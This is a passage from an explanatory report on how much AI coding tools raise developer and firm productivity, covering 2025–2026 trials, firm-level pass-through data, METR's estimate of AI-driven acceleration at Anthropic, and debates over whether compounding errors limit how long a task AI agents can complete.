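Here *U* is the researcher's overall gain, β is the share of time that went on coding before AI, *g* is how many times faster coding has become, and σ is how easily extra code can make up for less of the other work. When σ is close to 1, the formula reduces to *g*^β. If coding used to take a third of the time and is now eight times as fast, the overall gain is then the cube root of 8, or 2. The calculation depends on the assumption that eight times as much merged code means eight times as much useful coding, not just wordier code.

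The research group Epoch AI had the same problem when it studied the engineers who build Codex. It had no comparison group of engineers working without AI, so it used AI models to guess how long the work would have taken without AI. It calls its result an upper bound.

### Comparing one model with another

METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026) avoids both the guessing and the refusals. Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud gave all participants the same task, so nobody could hold back the work that suited AI best. Everyone could use AI, but the researchers randomly assigned them either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that trains an existing AI model further. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved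 in eight, which makes them about 1.8 times as fast.

The pilot compares two AI models and has no group without AI, so its 1.8x speedup isn't a newer measurement of the same thing as the 19% slowdown. Still, it makes a slowdown on this task hard to believe. If Fable 5 were no faster than working by hand, people using Opus 4.6 would have taken 1.8 times as long as they would have without AI, a much worse slowdown than METR measured with early-2025 tools.

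This result may not apply well to other work. An AI can time a script, change it and time it again, so it gets constant, exact feedback that work on a large shared project often lacks. The 1.8 figure also depends on how progress slows over the eight hours. If the last few hours bring only small improvements, a model that ends slightly ahead of another can reach the other model's final result hours earlier. METR published the pilot as a research note, which gets less review than its main research.

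On June 12, 2026, an American export-control order cut off access to Fable 5, and until July 1 developers who had been using it in Claude Code went back to older models, mostly Opus 4.8. Yining Hua of Harvard studied how the interruption affected their ordinary work. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated summary of Hua's paper, reports that the rate at which developers got work merged into their projects barely changed. It also reports that five model upgrades during 2026 made no reliable difference, while starting to use a coding agent at all raised the amount of merged work far more than upgrading did.

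Hua's evidence is observational and covers less than three weeks without Fable 5. Merging also depends on how fast colleagues review changes, so developers may have worked more slowly without merging less. Opus 4.8 is a later model than the Opus 4.6 used in METR's pilot. Still, the result is a good reason not to apply the 1.8 figure to everyday programming.

### Citing the 2025 trial in late 2026

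In late 2026, AI probably makes experienced developers faster on the programming they choose to give it, but the size of the gain is very uncertain. The only randomized comparison described here between newer tools and no AI found a time saving of around 6%, which is probably too low because of known biases. The estimates of twofold or threefold gains come from methods that probably overstate the effect.

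The 2025 slowdown is therefore a result about the tools of early 2025. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) correctly cites the trial as evidence that "the tools available to them" slowed developers in familiar code. *AI-driven Software Development* (2026) presents the slowdown as an important counterpoint to studies that found gains, but doesn't mention the age of the tools in that discussion, so a reader could easily mistake the slowdown for a current finding. The trial's other result, that developers misjudged their own speed, remains more relevant because most of the newer evidence consists of people or AI models judging how long work would have taken.

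METR has suggested ways to restore a control group. Shorter, better-paid experiments might persuade more people to do every task they are given. Researchers could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, so that holding back particular tasks would be pointless. But more developers might then refuse to take part, and the experiment would be worse at detecting small effects. Even if nobody refused, a new trial would measure something different from METR's early 2025 study, which compared AI with the way these developers normally worked. By late 2026, working with agents is normal, and developers who give them up for a study may be out of practice at working without them.

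If developers submit only tasks they are still willing to do without AI, and AI keeps improving, future trials will increasingly consist of the tasks where it helps least. The measured gain could stay near zero for years while the real gain grew. Another small gain from a trial of this design would therefore be weak evidence of a limit on AI's abilities, unless the researchers had chosen the tasks themselves.

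## When programmers work faster, do their companies produce more?

So far, AI has increased programmers' code output much more than their companies' overall output. Across 718 firms, agents raised the amount of code by 20% to 30%, but any increase in finished work was too small to distinguish from zero. The strongest evidence to the contrary comes from AI laboratories. Anthropic's models now seem to improve about twice as fast as before, probably in large part because of AI. Pass-through, the share of one person's or one step's productivity gain that shows up in the whole firm's output, depends on how much of the work AI speeds up and whether people can keep up with the rest.

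### How a gain shrinks

Suppose a company needs 100 hours of work to deliver a new feature. Programmers spend 30 hours writing the code, colleagues spend 20 reviewing it, and staff spend the other 50 deciding what to build and designing, testing and releasing it. If AI doubles the speed of coding, those 30 hours become 15 and the total falls by 15%. But reviewers may have more code to read, or more mistakes to find. If review takes 24 hours instead of 20, the total falls by only 11%.

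At 89 hours per feature, the same staff can deliver about 12% more features. Coding speed rose 100%, so pass-through is about 12%. Most of the loss occurs because coding was less than a third of the work to begin with. Even instant coding with no extra review would leave 70 hours per feature and raise output by 43%. Slower review adds back only 4 of the 15 hours saved.

The example assumes that people can move freely between steps. If only a few senior engineers can review code and they are already fully busy, faster coding lengthens their queue, and the company delivers nothing extra.

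### Evidence from 718 firms

Chen and Stratton (2026) measured pass-through directly in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* by following software from the first line of code to the finished feature. The two Harvard economists used data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams' work. The data cover about 700,000 workers and 300 million work events, such as code changes, completed tasks and meetings, between January 2021 and March 2026.

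The firms adopted AI tools at different times, which Chen and Stratton used to estimate the tools' effect. For example, firm A might introduce agents in March while firm B waits another year. If A goes from 100 finished tasks a month in winter to 112 in summer, and B goes from 100 to 108, the estimated effect is 4 tasks a month, not 12, because B's growth suggests what would have happened at A without agents. Economists call this a staggered difference-in-differences design. It controls for lasting differences between firms and for anything that affects all of them at once, such as a recession.

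Other changes that coincide with adoption can still distort the result. If firms tend to buy agents just before they expand, the expansion will look like an effect of AI. Chen and Stratton argue that the timing is partly accidental, because security checks, legal approval and pilot projects take much longer at some firms than at others. This is plausible, though firms that speed up their approvals may be speeding up other things too.

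| Measure | After adopting assistants | After adopting agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12%, not significant | +30% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | +5%, not significant | +23% |
| Finished tasks and projects | small rise, not significant | small rise, not significant |

Chen and Stratton count a task as finished only once its code is running in the product. They can rule out that agents raised finished output by more than 12%. Bigger tasks could hide a gain, so they trained a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each one. The average predicted length did not change. Their counts would still miss small programs that nobody registered as tasks, and improvements in the quality of features.

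The study shows that output grew by much less than code did, but it doesn't show that agents add nothing. With the hours in the example above, programmers who wrote code 30% faster would raise the company's output by about 7% even if review got no slower, and the data are consistent with a gain of that size as well as with no gain.

Companies might instead have kept output steady and employed fewer people. Chen and Stratton found no sign of this in total employment, and they can rule out a fall of more than 2.9% after firms adopted agents. Their estimate for engineers is much less precise and rules out only a fall of more than 13.8%, so firms could have cut one engineering job in ten without the study detecting it.

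### Is code review the bottleneck?

After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and programmers had to revise a larger share of their changes. The increase in code would explain why reviews took longer, but not why a larger share of changes needed revision. The changes themselves probably needed more work, perhaps because they were worse or larger. Lines of code rose by 30% and pull requests by 23%, so the average pull request grew by roughly 6%.

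When Jellyfish announced a preliminary version of the study, covering 500 companies, it reported that code quality did not seem to be suffering. Both findings can be true, since reviewers may catch the additional problems before release. If so, companies are keeping quality steady by spending more time on review.

Other data fit the same explanation. CircleCI, whose service automatically tests and builds software, analysed 28 million runs of its customers' workflows. According to the publisher O'Reilly, activity rose sharply on feature branches, the separate copies where programmers try out changes, while the flow of changes into the main version stayed flat or fell.

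A bottleneck at review at present weakens the argument that competition will push companies towards autonomy, because a company that buys agents gains little over its rivals. But, as Amdahl's law predicts, faster coding also gives companies more to gain from dropping human review. In the example, before AI, dropping review would have cut 100 hours to 80 and raised output by 25%. With AI, it would cut 89 hours to 65 and raise output by 37%. The extra revisions are a reason to keep review, since they suggest that reviewers now have more to correct.

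### From code to releases and users

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that gains also shrink among individual developers. They studied more than 100,000 people on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and used Microsoft's records to see when each began using an AI tool. They compared each new user with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week one year earlier. Developers from the same year would have been a worse comparison because many who appear not to use AI use it privately.

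The study covers autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone until a task is done. Together, the three raised lines of code about 17-fold, commits 2.8-fold and pull requests 2.5-fold. Releases, the versions that developers make available to users, rose only 1.3-fold.

These gains are far larger than those Chen and Stratton found, partly because Demirer and colleagues measured people who had chosen to use the tools, whereas a firm's average includes employees who ignore them. People may also take up a new tool when they have a lot of code to write. Demirer and colleagues matched developers on their activity over the previous 12 weeks, and checked that the same method did not produce false effects for coding tools without AI. But matching on past activity can't fully account for what a developer was about to do, so the size of the gains is less certain than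 the way they shrink.

To explain the shrinking, Demirer and colleagues model each stage of production as a combination of the work arriving from the stage before and the human effort added to it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In the standard form of such a model, this gives

*Y* = [*a*·*W*^−3 + (1 − *a*)·*H*^−3]^(−1/3)

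Here *Y* is the output of a stage, *W* is the work arriving from the stage before, *H* is human effort, and *a* is the weight of *W*. If both inputs start at 1 and count equally, doubling *W* raises output by 21%. Increasing *W* without limit raises it by only 26%, because the stage still needs human effort.

An elasticity estimated from today's working methods may change. Demirer told MIT Sloan that AI can also speed up the slow later steps, as long as they don't depend on technical or institutional knowledge. This exception is large because unwritten knowledge was one likely reason for the slowdown in METR's 2025 trial.

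Demirer and colleagues also examined apps released to the public. Since mid-2025, more new apps have appeared on Apple's App Store, the Chrome Web Store and, less sharply, Google Play, with little change on the software site SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase on any of the four, and a growing share of new apps had almost no users. Either many of these apps are poor or people take time to discover good ones. Total use is a crude measure of value, because people have limited time for apps and a better one may replace another. The study also leaves out software that companies write for themselves or for other businesses, which is much of what programmers produce.

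Surveys mainly show how common the tools have become. According to the blogger Dubach, the 2025 report from DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, found that 90% of respondents used AI. The research company DX surveyed 121,000 developers and found that 92.6% used AI coding tools at least monthly. Output could still have risen only slightly even if nearly all developers use AI, especially if some use it only once a month.

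Simple comparisons between companies can mislead as well. In its own benchmark, Jellyfish reports that companies in the top quarter for AI use complete twice as many pull requests as those that use it least. Chen and Stratton, using Jellyfish's data, attributed a rise of only 23% to agents. Part of the difference is probably because fast-moving companies adopt more AI, but the two comparisons also cover different amounts of AI use.

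### AI laboratories

If low pass-through were universal, it would also affect the companies that build AI. Most of the eightfold rise in Anthropic's code came in the first half of 2026; Thomas Kwa of METR notes that output per person in late 2025 was only 2.5 times its earlier level. But a writer on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers might be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because people can now easily produce code of very low value. A reader objected that developers at good companies are still responsible for the quality of the code they submit.

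Anthropic also tracks the share of its AI research and development that AI carries out. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this figure as a way for the public to see how far AI is building its own successors. By August 2026, Claude led about 26% of this work, up from less than 1% in February, and did none of it fully autonomously. "Led" means roughly that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised.

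According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal chat and other documents, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was, so Claude was grading its own contribution. A consistently generous grader would have inflated the February figure as well, so bias alone doesn't easily explain the rise. Still, the figure describes who does the work and doesn't measure how much more the company achieves.

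### METR's estimate of faster progress

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best evidence about what Anthropic achieves. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 times or 3 times.

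Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But the interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable assumptions, such as those about how task difficulty varies, give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

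When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. An unusually slow period before late 2025 could also make later progress look faster than it was.

METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty, and is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training does not explain it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one Anthropic researcher named hiring as probably the biggest factor, and that the staff had no consensus on how much was due to AI.

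Outsiders cannot check the attribution to AI, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR took no payment and controlled its own conclusions, so its judgment deserves more weight than a company's announcement. Its other findings also suggest that Anthropic's public statements had been cautious. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, while its private report gave a central estimate of a speedup of just under two times and called a doubling plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

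### Why a laboratory might gain more

Even if AI doubled Anthropic's progress, its pass-through may be no higher than an ordinary software company's, because the initial gain in staff speed may have been much larger. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said their best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. If they were right and the company's progress doubled, a 1,100% gain in their speed became a 100% gain in progress, a pass-through of 9%. That is slightly below the 12% in the software company example.

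Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains how so large a gain could shrink so much. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons as follows:

- Models improve through better methods and through larger training runs. If only the methods improve faster, they must do so perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress.
- Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress on methods grows with the square root of the work, so researchers must get through 4 to 9 times as much.
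- Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to about 10 times.

Cotra works backwards from the doubling, so her figure can't confirm that AI caused it. Pass-through is much higher in Kwa's model. If coding used to take half of researchers' time, they became about 2.8 times as productive. Research overall would then be about 1.8 times as fast if labour matters slightly more than computing power, a pass-through of over 40%. With estimates from 9% to over 40%, nobody can say with confidence that pass-through is higher at Anthropic.

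There are good reasons to think it could be. By Anthropic's measure, Claude at least collaborated in more than 90% of research and development. If AI doubled the speed of work that takes up 90 of the 100 hours in the earlier example, the total would fall to 55 hours and output would rise by 82%, compared with 18% when AI speeds up only coding and doesn't lengthen review. A researcher also told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more of them.

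Success in AI research is also unusually easy to measure. A program can score a new model on a benchmark within hours, whereas a new feature has to satisfy colleagues and then attract users. This probably raises pass-through, but it also limits what METR's estimate shows, because progress on well-specified tasks may not carry over to work with less clearly defined goals.

A laboratory can also ease one bottleneck by adding computers for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to do this as its researchers became faster, and that counting the extra computing power cuts AI's share of the acceleration to below half. METR's confidence about training compute doesn't settle this objection, because training a model and testing ideas for the next one are different uses of computers. If Tadepalli is right,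 AI contributed less than METR thought, but the case shows how a company can raise pass-through by adding capacity at the step that limits it.

Anthropic still has some bottlenecks. O'Reilly reports that Fiona Fung, an engineering director for Claude Code, said in June 2026 that verification, code review and security now slow her team down, while writing code rarely does. METR saw no bottleneck that would clearly prevent research as a whole from accelerating further, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion.

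METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described early "signs of life". Anthropic's faster progress is therefore good evidence that AI can greatly speed up an organisation whose work suits AI, but much weaker evidence that agents can do that work unsupervised.

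## Do small errors add up to make long tasks impossible?

Small errors add up, and agents generally succeed less often as tasks get longer. But errors make long tasks impossible only if error rates stop falling and agents cannot fix their mistakes, and nobody has shown that either is true. The more immediate problem is that an agent with a 50% chance of finishing an hour-long task may be reliable only on tasks that take a person less than a minute.

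### The compounding argument

Suppose a task has *n* steps, an agent gets each step wrong with probability *e*, and a single error ruins the task. If the errors are independent, so that one makes the next neither more nor less likely, the chance of success is

*P* = (1 − *e*)^*n*

An agent that gets 99% of steps right finishes a 100-step task only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it finishes 90% of the time. To have a 90% chance of completing 1,000 steps, it has to get each step right about 99.99% of the time. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in March 2025 that a 1% error rate over a 5,000-step plan "compounds like compound interest" (Fortune, 2025). By the same calculation, the chance of completing that plan without a mistake is less than one in a billion trillion.

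Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer then at Meta, used the same formula to argue that language models face a lasting limit. These models are autoregressive, meaning they produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each based on the ones before it. In slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) wrote that every token has some probability *e* of leaving the set of correct answers, so an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. He called such models "doomed" and the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

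If every token counts as a step, the formula makes a fully correct long answer very unlikely. Miranda (2026) calculates in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that an error rate of 1% halves the chance of a fully correct answer about every 70 tokens, and a rate of 0.1% halves it about every 700. Even at the lower rate, an answer of 7,000 tokens, or roughly ten pages, would have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fully correct. Miranda accepts the algebra but questions the assumptions that the error rate *e* is constant, that errors are independent, and that the model never recovers from one.

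LeCun had already conceded that the argument was idealised, calling independence "a very strong assumption" in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. He also gave a reason to expect errors to persist. Developers can train a model on the questions most people ask, but those are a tiny fraction of the questions people could ask, and the model may fail on the rest. This is a reasonable argument that *e* will stay above zero, but it doesn't show how far above, and the formula is extremely sensitive to the size of *e*.

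### How small gains lengthen tasks

The same formula also supports optimists. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve it for the longest task that an agent can finish with a chosen probability of success *s*:

*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(1 − *e*)

| Steps the agent gets right | Longest task at 50% success | Longest task at 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 steps | 10 steps |
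| 99.9% | 693 steps | 105 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 1,054 steps |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would hardly be noticeable on a test of single steps, but it makes feasible tasks ten times as long. For feasible tasks to double in length every seven months, as METR originally estimated, the error rate has to halve every seven months. Starting from a 1% error rate, accuracy has to rise by half a percentage point in the first seven months and a quarter of a point in the next seven. Gains in per-step accuracy can therefore seem to be running out while the length of feasible tasks still grows exponentially.

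Compounding puts a permanent limit on task length only if the error rate per step has a floor. If agents could never get below 0.1% and never repaired a mistake, they would probably fail at any task longer than about 700 steps. The formula doesn't show whether such a floor exists. It does imply that agents' abilities are fragile, since an agent whose reliability per step slips from 99.9% to 99% in an unfamiliar setting can manage tasks only a tenth as long at the same success rate.

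### An agent's half-life

In real work it is often unclear what counts as a step. Fixing a bug could be one step or fifty. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, avoids this problem by measuring tasks in human time, as METR does. He takes from survival analysis the idea of a hazard rate, which is the chance that an agent fails in the next stretch of a task, given that it has not failed so far. If the hazard rate is constant, an agent has a half-life, like a radioactive atom, and its half-life is its 50% time horizon:

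*S*(*t*) = 0.5^(*t*/*h*)

Here *S*(*t*) is the chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t*, and *h* is the 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has only a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

In Ord's formula, the horizon at success rate *p* is ln(*p*)/ln(0.5) times the 50% horizon, or about 1/3 of it at 80%, 1/69 at 99% and 1/693 at 99.9%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data that Ord used, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The formula predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR estimated 15, which is close given how noisy the data are. The formula also implies that the model was 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person up to 51 seconds, and 99.9% reliable only on tasks of up to 5 seconds.

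On this account, unreliability delays long tasks if horizons keep doubling every seven months. Ord calculates that the 99% horizon reaches a given length about four years after the 50% horizon, and the 99.9% horizon about six years after. Each additional nine of reliability adds roughly two years, so a company that could tolerate only one failure in a million would wait about twelve years.

Ord found that his one-parameter curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own two-parameter curve. He tentatively inferred that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that the agents of the time were not very good at recovering from mistakes. The people METR timed did better on long tasks than a constant hazard predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours, which implies a success rate of 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. People may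 be better than agents at correcting their mistakes. Or the human results may combine people of different ability, with the most able accounting for most of the successes on long tasks.

### Does the risk fall as a task goes on?

Hamilton (2026) thought a constant hazard implausible and compared agents with whales. A blue whale has a thousand times as many cells as a person but does not get a thousand times as much cancer, probably because large, long-lived animals evolved better ways of correcting errors. To see whether agents had anything similar, he fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to change during a task:

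*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*λ*)^*κ*)

Here *λ* sets the overall length of task that an agent can handle, and *κ* sets how the hazard changes as the task goes on. If *κ* is 1, the hazard is constant, as in Ord's model. If *κ* is below 1, the hazard falls, and if it is above 1, the hazard rises. Hamilton's estimates of *κ* were between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading AI models and about 0.37 for people. He took this to mean that agents that get through the start of a task become less likely to fail, and that this effect is stronger in people. More capable models had a lower hazard overall but no lower *κ*.

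This changed Ord's mind, and in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) he accepted that the hazard probably isn't constant. He was convinced because *κ* came out below 1 for every model, not because the curve fit well, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. With *κ* at 0.6, an agent completes 20% of tasks four times as long as its 50% horizon, against 6% if the hazard is constant. But it also fails more often on short tasks than it would with a constant hazard, so the tasks it can complete very reliably are shorter.

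Jacob Hilton explained the pattern by difficulty. A longer task is more likely to contain one especially hard part, and an agent may fail because of that part, not because it has had more chances to slip. Hilton, in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, imagines that a task draws *m* random numbers, one for each of its parts, and that the AI model draws *a* of them, more if it is abler. The model succeeds if it draws the highest number of all, which happens with probability

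*P* = *a* / (*a* + *m*)

Doubling the length of a task then lowers success from 50% to 33%, compared with 25% in Ord's first model. If *m* is proportional to human time, the result is METR's curve with a slope of exactly 1. METR's code had fitted slopes ranging from 0.71 to 1.13 for fourteen AI models. Ord replied that he liked the idea but found it odd to count only the hardest part, since an agent has to get through the others too. Hilton agrees that an agent can fail on an easy part, but objects that a constant hazard doesn't account for recovery from small errors.

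These models differ moderately at an 80% success rate and enormously at the higher rates that unsupervised work often requires. For an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, they imply:

| Required success rate | Constant hazard | Hardest part (slope 1) | Falling hazard (*κ* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 19 minutes | 15 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes | 7 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 99% | 52 seconds | 36 seconds | 3 seconds |
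| 99.9% | 5 seconds | 4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |

No real task takes a person 0.07 seconds, so the last figure mostly reflects how far the curve extends beyond its data. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve and METR's curve fitted about equally well, with each the better fit for seven models. The fitted Weibull curve's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as that of METR's fitted curve, and Ord concluded that such horizons are "deeply uncertain". Hamilton estimates that if failures are as rare as one in 10,000, researchers would need more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks to settle the matter.

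The debate about the hazard rested on a mistake. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved in November that a horizon curve cannot show that the hazard falls during a task, because the curve compares short tasks with different, longer ones. Suppose an agent has a constant 1% chance of failing per minute in half of all tasks and a constant 10% chance in the other half. It completes 63% of ten-minute tasks. If all tasks had the same constant hazard, it would complete 15% of forty-minute tasks, but it actually completes 34%, nearly all of them from the easier half. A Weibull curve fitted to these results would show a falling hazard, although the hazard is constant within each task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao also shows that a curve like METR's is compatible with a hazard that rises during every task.

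Repeating the same task provides some of the missing information. If the hazard is constant within each task, two attempts at a task both succeed as often as one attempt at a task twice as long. In the example, two attempts at a ten-minute task both succeed 47% of the time, the same rate as single attempts at twenty-minute tasks. If two attempts both succeed more often than one attempt at a task twice as long, the hazard rises during tasks.

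Zhao applied the test to two releases of METR's data, one with about 42,000 runs and a later one with 24,000. No model had a clearly falling hazard. In the older release, all five of the strongest models had a rising hazard when Zhao compared runs from different batches. In the later release, Zhao could compare only five of the strongest models this way, and three had a rising hazard. But when Zhao used only tasks for which METR had timed people, none of the ten strongest models in that release had a clearly rising hazard.

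We would expect a rising hazard if mistakes led to more mistakes. It could also mean that difficulty grows faster than human time, so that a two-hour task is more than twice as hard for an agent as a one-hour task. Zhao's test also assumes things the data can't confirm, such as that the runs of a task are independent. Hamilton's reassuring result has therefore lost its support, but the evidence for the opposite is still weak. To learn what happens within a task, researchers have to make the same task longer.

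### Experiments that vary length

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning and supplies all the necessary facts, so almost all of its difficulty comes from its length. They gave AI models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

All but the smallest models were almost always right on the first turn. But after 15 turns, even the best of the seven, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% would take 69 turns to fall that low. The models had become less accurate as they went on. To find out why, the researchers changed the record of earlier turns that a model could see. When the record contained no mistakes, accuracy was somewhat lower at turn 100 than at the start,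 so length alone reduces accuracy. When they inserted mistakes, accuracy at turn 100 was lower still, and it dropped further the more mistakes they inserted.

Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. A model learns in training to continue a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a text full of mistakes may be another mistake. Much larger models, with over 200 billion parameters, performed almost perfectly over 100 turns when the record contained no mistakes, but they still did worse when it did.

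Models that reason before answering did not have this problem. At turn 100, the reasoning versions of Qwen3 were equally accurate whether the earlier answers in the record were all wrong or all right. Reasoning also increased how many numbers a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Large models that answered directly managed no more than six. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. An 80% chance of success over 2,176 steps corresponds to an error rate of about 0.01% per step.

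Adding numbers is a favourable case, partly because the order doesn't matter and a model can add them in groups. Sinha and colleagues say that success at it is necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks. Still, the result fits poorly with LeCun's original argument. He expected systems that plan an answer before giving it, but thought their design would be extremely different from that of autoregressive models. Reasoning models instead plan by writing more tokens, which by his formula should have made them less accurate.

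But reasoning does not always protect a model from earlier mistakes. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, tested 11 models on eight kinds of reasoning task with failed attempts already in their context. Performance fell by 10–20%, and the new attempts tended to contain errors similar to the old ones. The effect persisted even when the models received outside feedback or correctly checked the earlier attempts themselves. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports performance drops of 10–42% after one earlier mistake and 24–62% after five. When seven open models answered difficult multiple-choice questions, more than three-quarters of their wrong answers repeated a mistake already in the conversation.

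The type of task may explain why these results differ from Sinha's. The reasoning models in Sinha's study added numbers without referring back to their earlier answers, whereas a failed attempt at a problem is a natural starting point for the next attempt at it. An agent that debugs a program constantly looks at its own failed attempts, so the later studies are probably a better guide to its work.

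Two other studies from 2026 measured how success declines over longer runs, and both draw more pessimistic conclusions than their data support. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten open models on 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing. The shortest tasks take people up to 5 minutes and the longest take at least two hours. Over 23,392 runs, with and without a notepad for the agent, success generally fell as tasks got longer. In the runs without the notepad, average success was 76% on the shortest tasks and 52% on the longest. The three best models fell from about 94% to about 80%.

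Khanal and colleagues argue that success falls faster than compounding predicts. Their example is Qwen3 30B, which completed 76% of the shortest tasks and 22% of those that take people between 30 minutes and two hours. They assume the longer tasks are about four times as long as the shortest, so compounding predicts 33%. But the longer tasks take people at least six times as long, so compounding predicts 19% or less, which is below the actual 22%. For the best models, compounding predicts far too steep a drop. Their success fell from 94% to 80%, but if the longer tasks are at least 24 times as long, compounding predicts 23% or less.

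Human time is a poor measure of how many steps an agent needs. Document tasks that take people 45 to 60 minutes may take an agent only four to eight actions. In document work, the average share of each task that agents completed barely changed between the shortest tasks and the longest (74% and 71%), while in programming it fell from 90% to 44%. Long tasks also seem to be harder from the start. One model, GLM-4.5 Air, failed before finishing the first part in 25% of the longest tasks but only 1% of the shortest, and errors had had little time to accumulate by that point. Each run also had limits on steps and text, so some agents may have failed long tasks only because they reached those limits.

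In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) varied the number of steps directly. In one task, an agent follows a hidden chain and must inspect each link to find the next. Mittal tested nine models, all small or old by late 2026. DeepSeek V3 always succeeded with chains of two and four links, but only 67% of the time with eight and 27% with sixteen. No model succeeded more than 33% of the time with sixteen. In long runs across the study, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last, and agents rarely recovered after their first error.

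This is better evidence of a rising hazard than any horizon curve, because the steps are all of the same kind. Mittal also calls eventual collapse a mathematical certainty because no model got every step right, but that follows only if agents can never repair an error. His projections for longer tasks are also unreliable. He reports an average accuracy of 61% per step, which compounds to 2% success over eight steps, but he projects 42%.

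Both studies tested DeepSeek V3. It completed 80% of Khanal's tasks of two hours or more, yet usually failed to follow sixteen links, which would take a person far less time. Evidently, there is no single task length at which an AI model starts to fail. Failure depends on what the steps are and on whether one mistake ruins the later steps.

### Catching and repairing mistakes

The compounding formula treats every error as final. Suppose instead that a check catches and repairs a share *c* of errors. The chance of success becomes

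*P* = (1 − *e*(1 − *c*))^*n*

If the agent gets 1% of steps wrong and the check catches 90% of those errors, the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. This is the same improvement as using a model with a tenth of the error rate. Adding a second, independent check of the same quality would give a 90% chance of completing 1,000 steps.

An agent can also recover several steps later. Miranda treats an agent as either on track or off track at each step. If it goes off track with probability *e* per step and gets back with probability *r*, its chance of being on track settles at *r*/(*r* + *e*). With a 1% chance of going wrong and a 10% chance of recovering, that is 91%, however long the task. Without recovery, the chance of still being on track after 1,000 steps is 0.004%. Miranda proposes to test which pattern fits an AI model that works with an automatic proof checker, but has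 not yet reported results. People rely on recovery too. A programmer who gets one line in a hundred wrong can still finish a 10,000-line program, because tests and colleagues find most of the errors.

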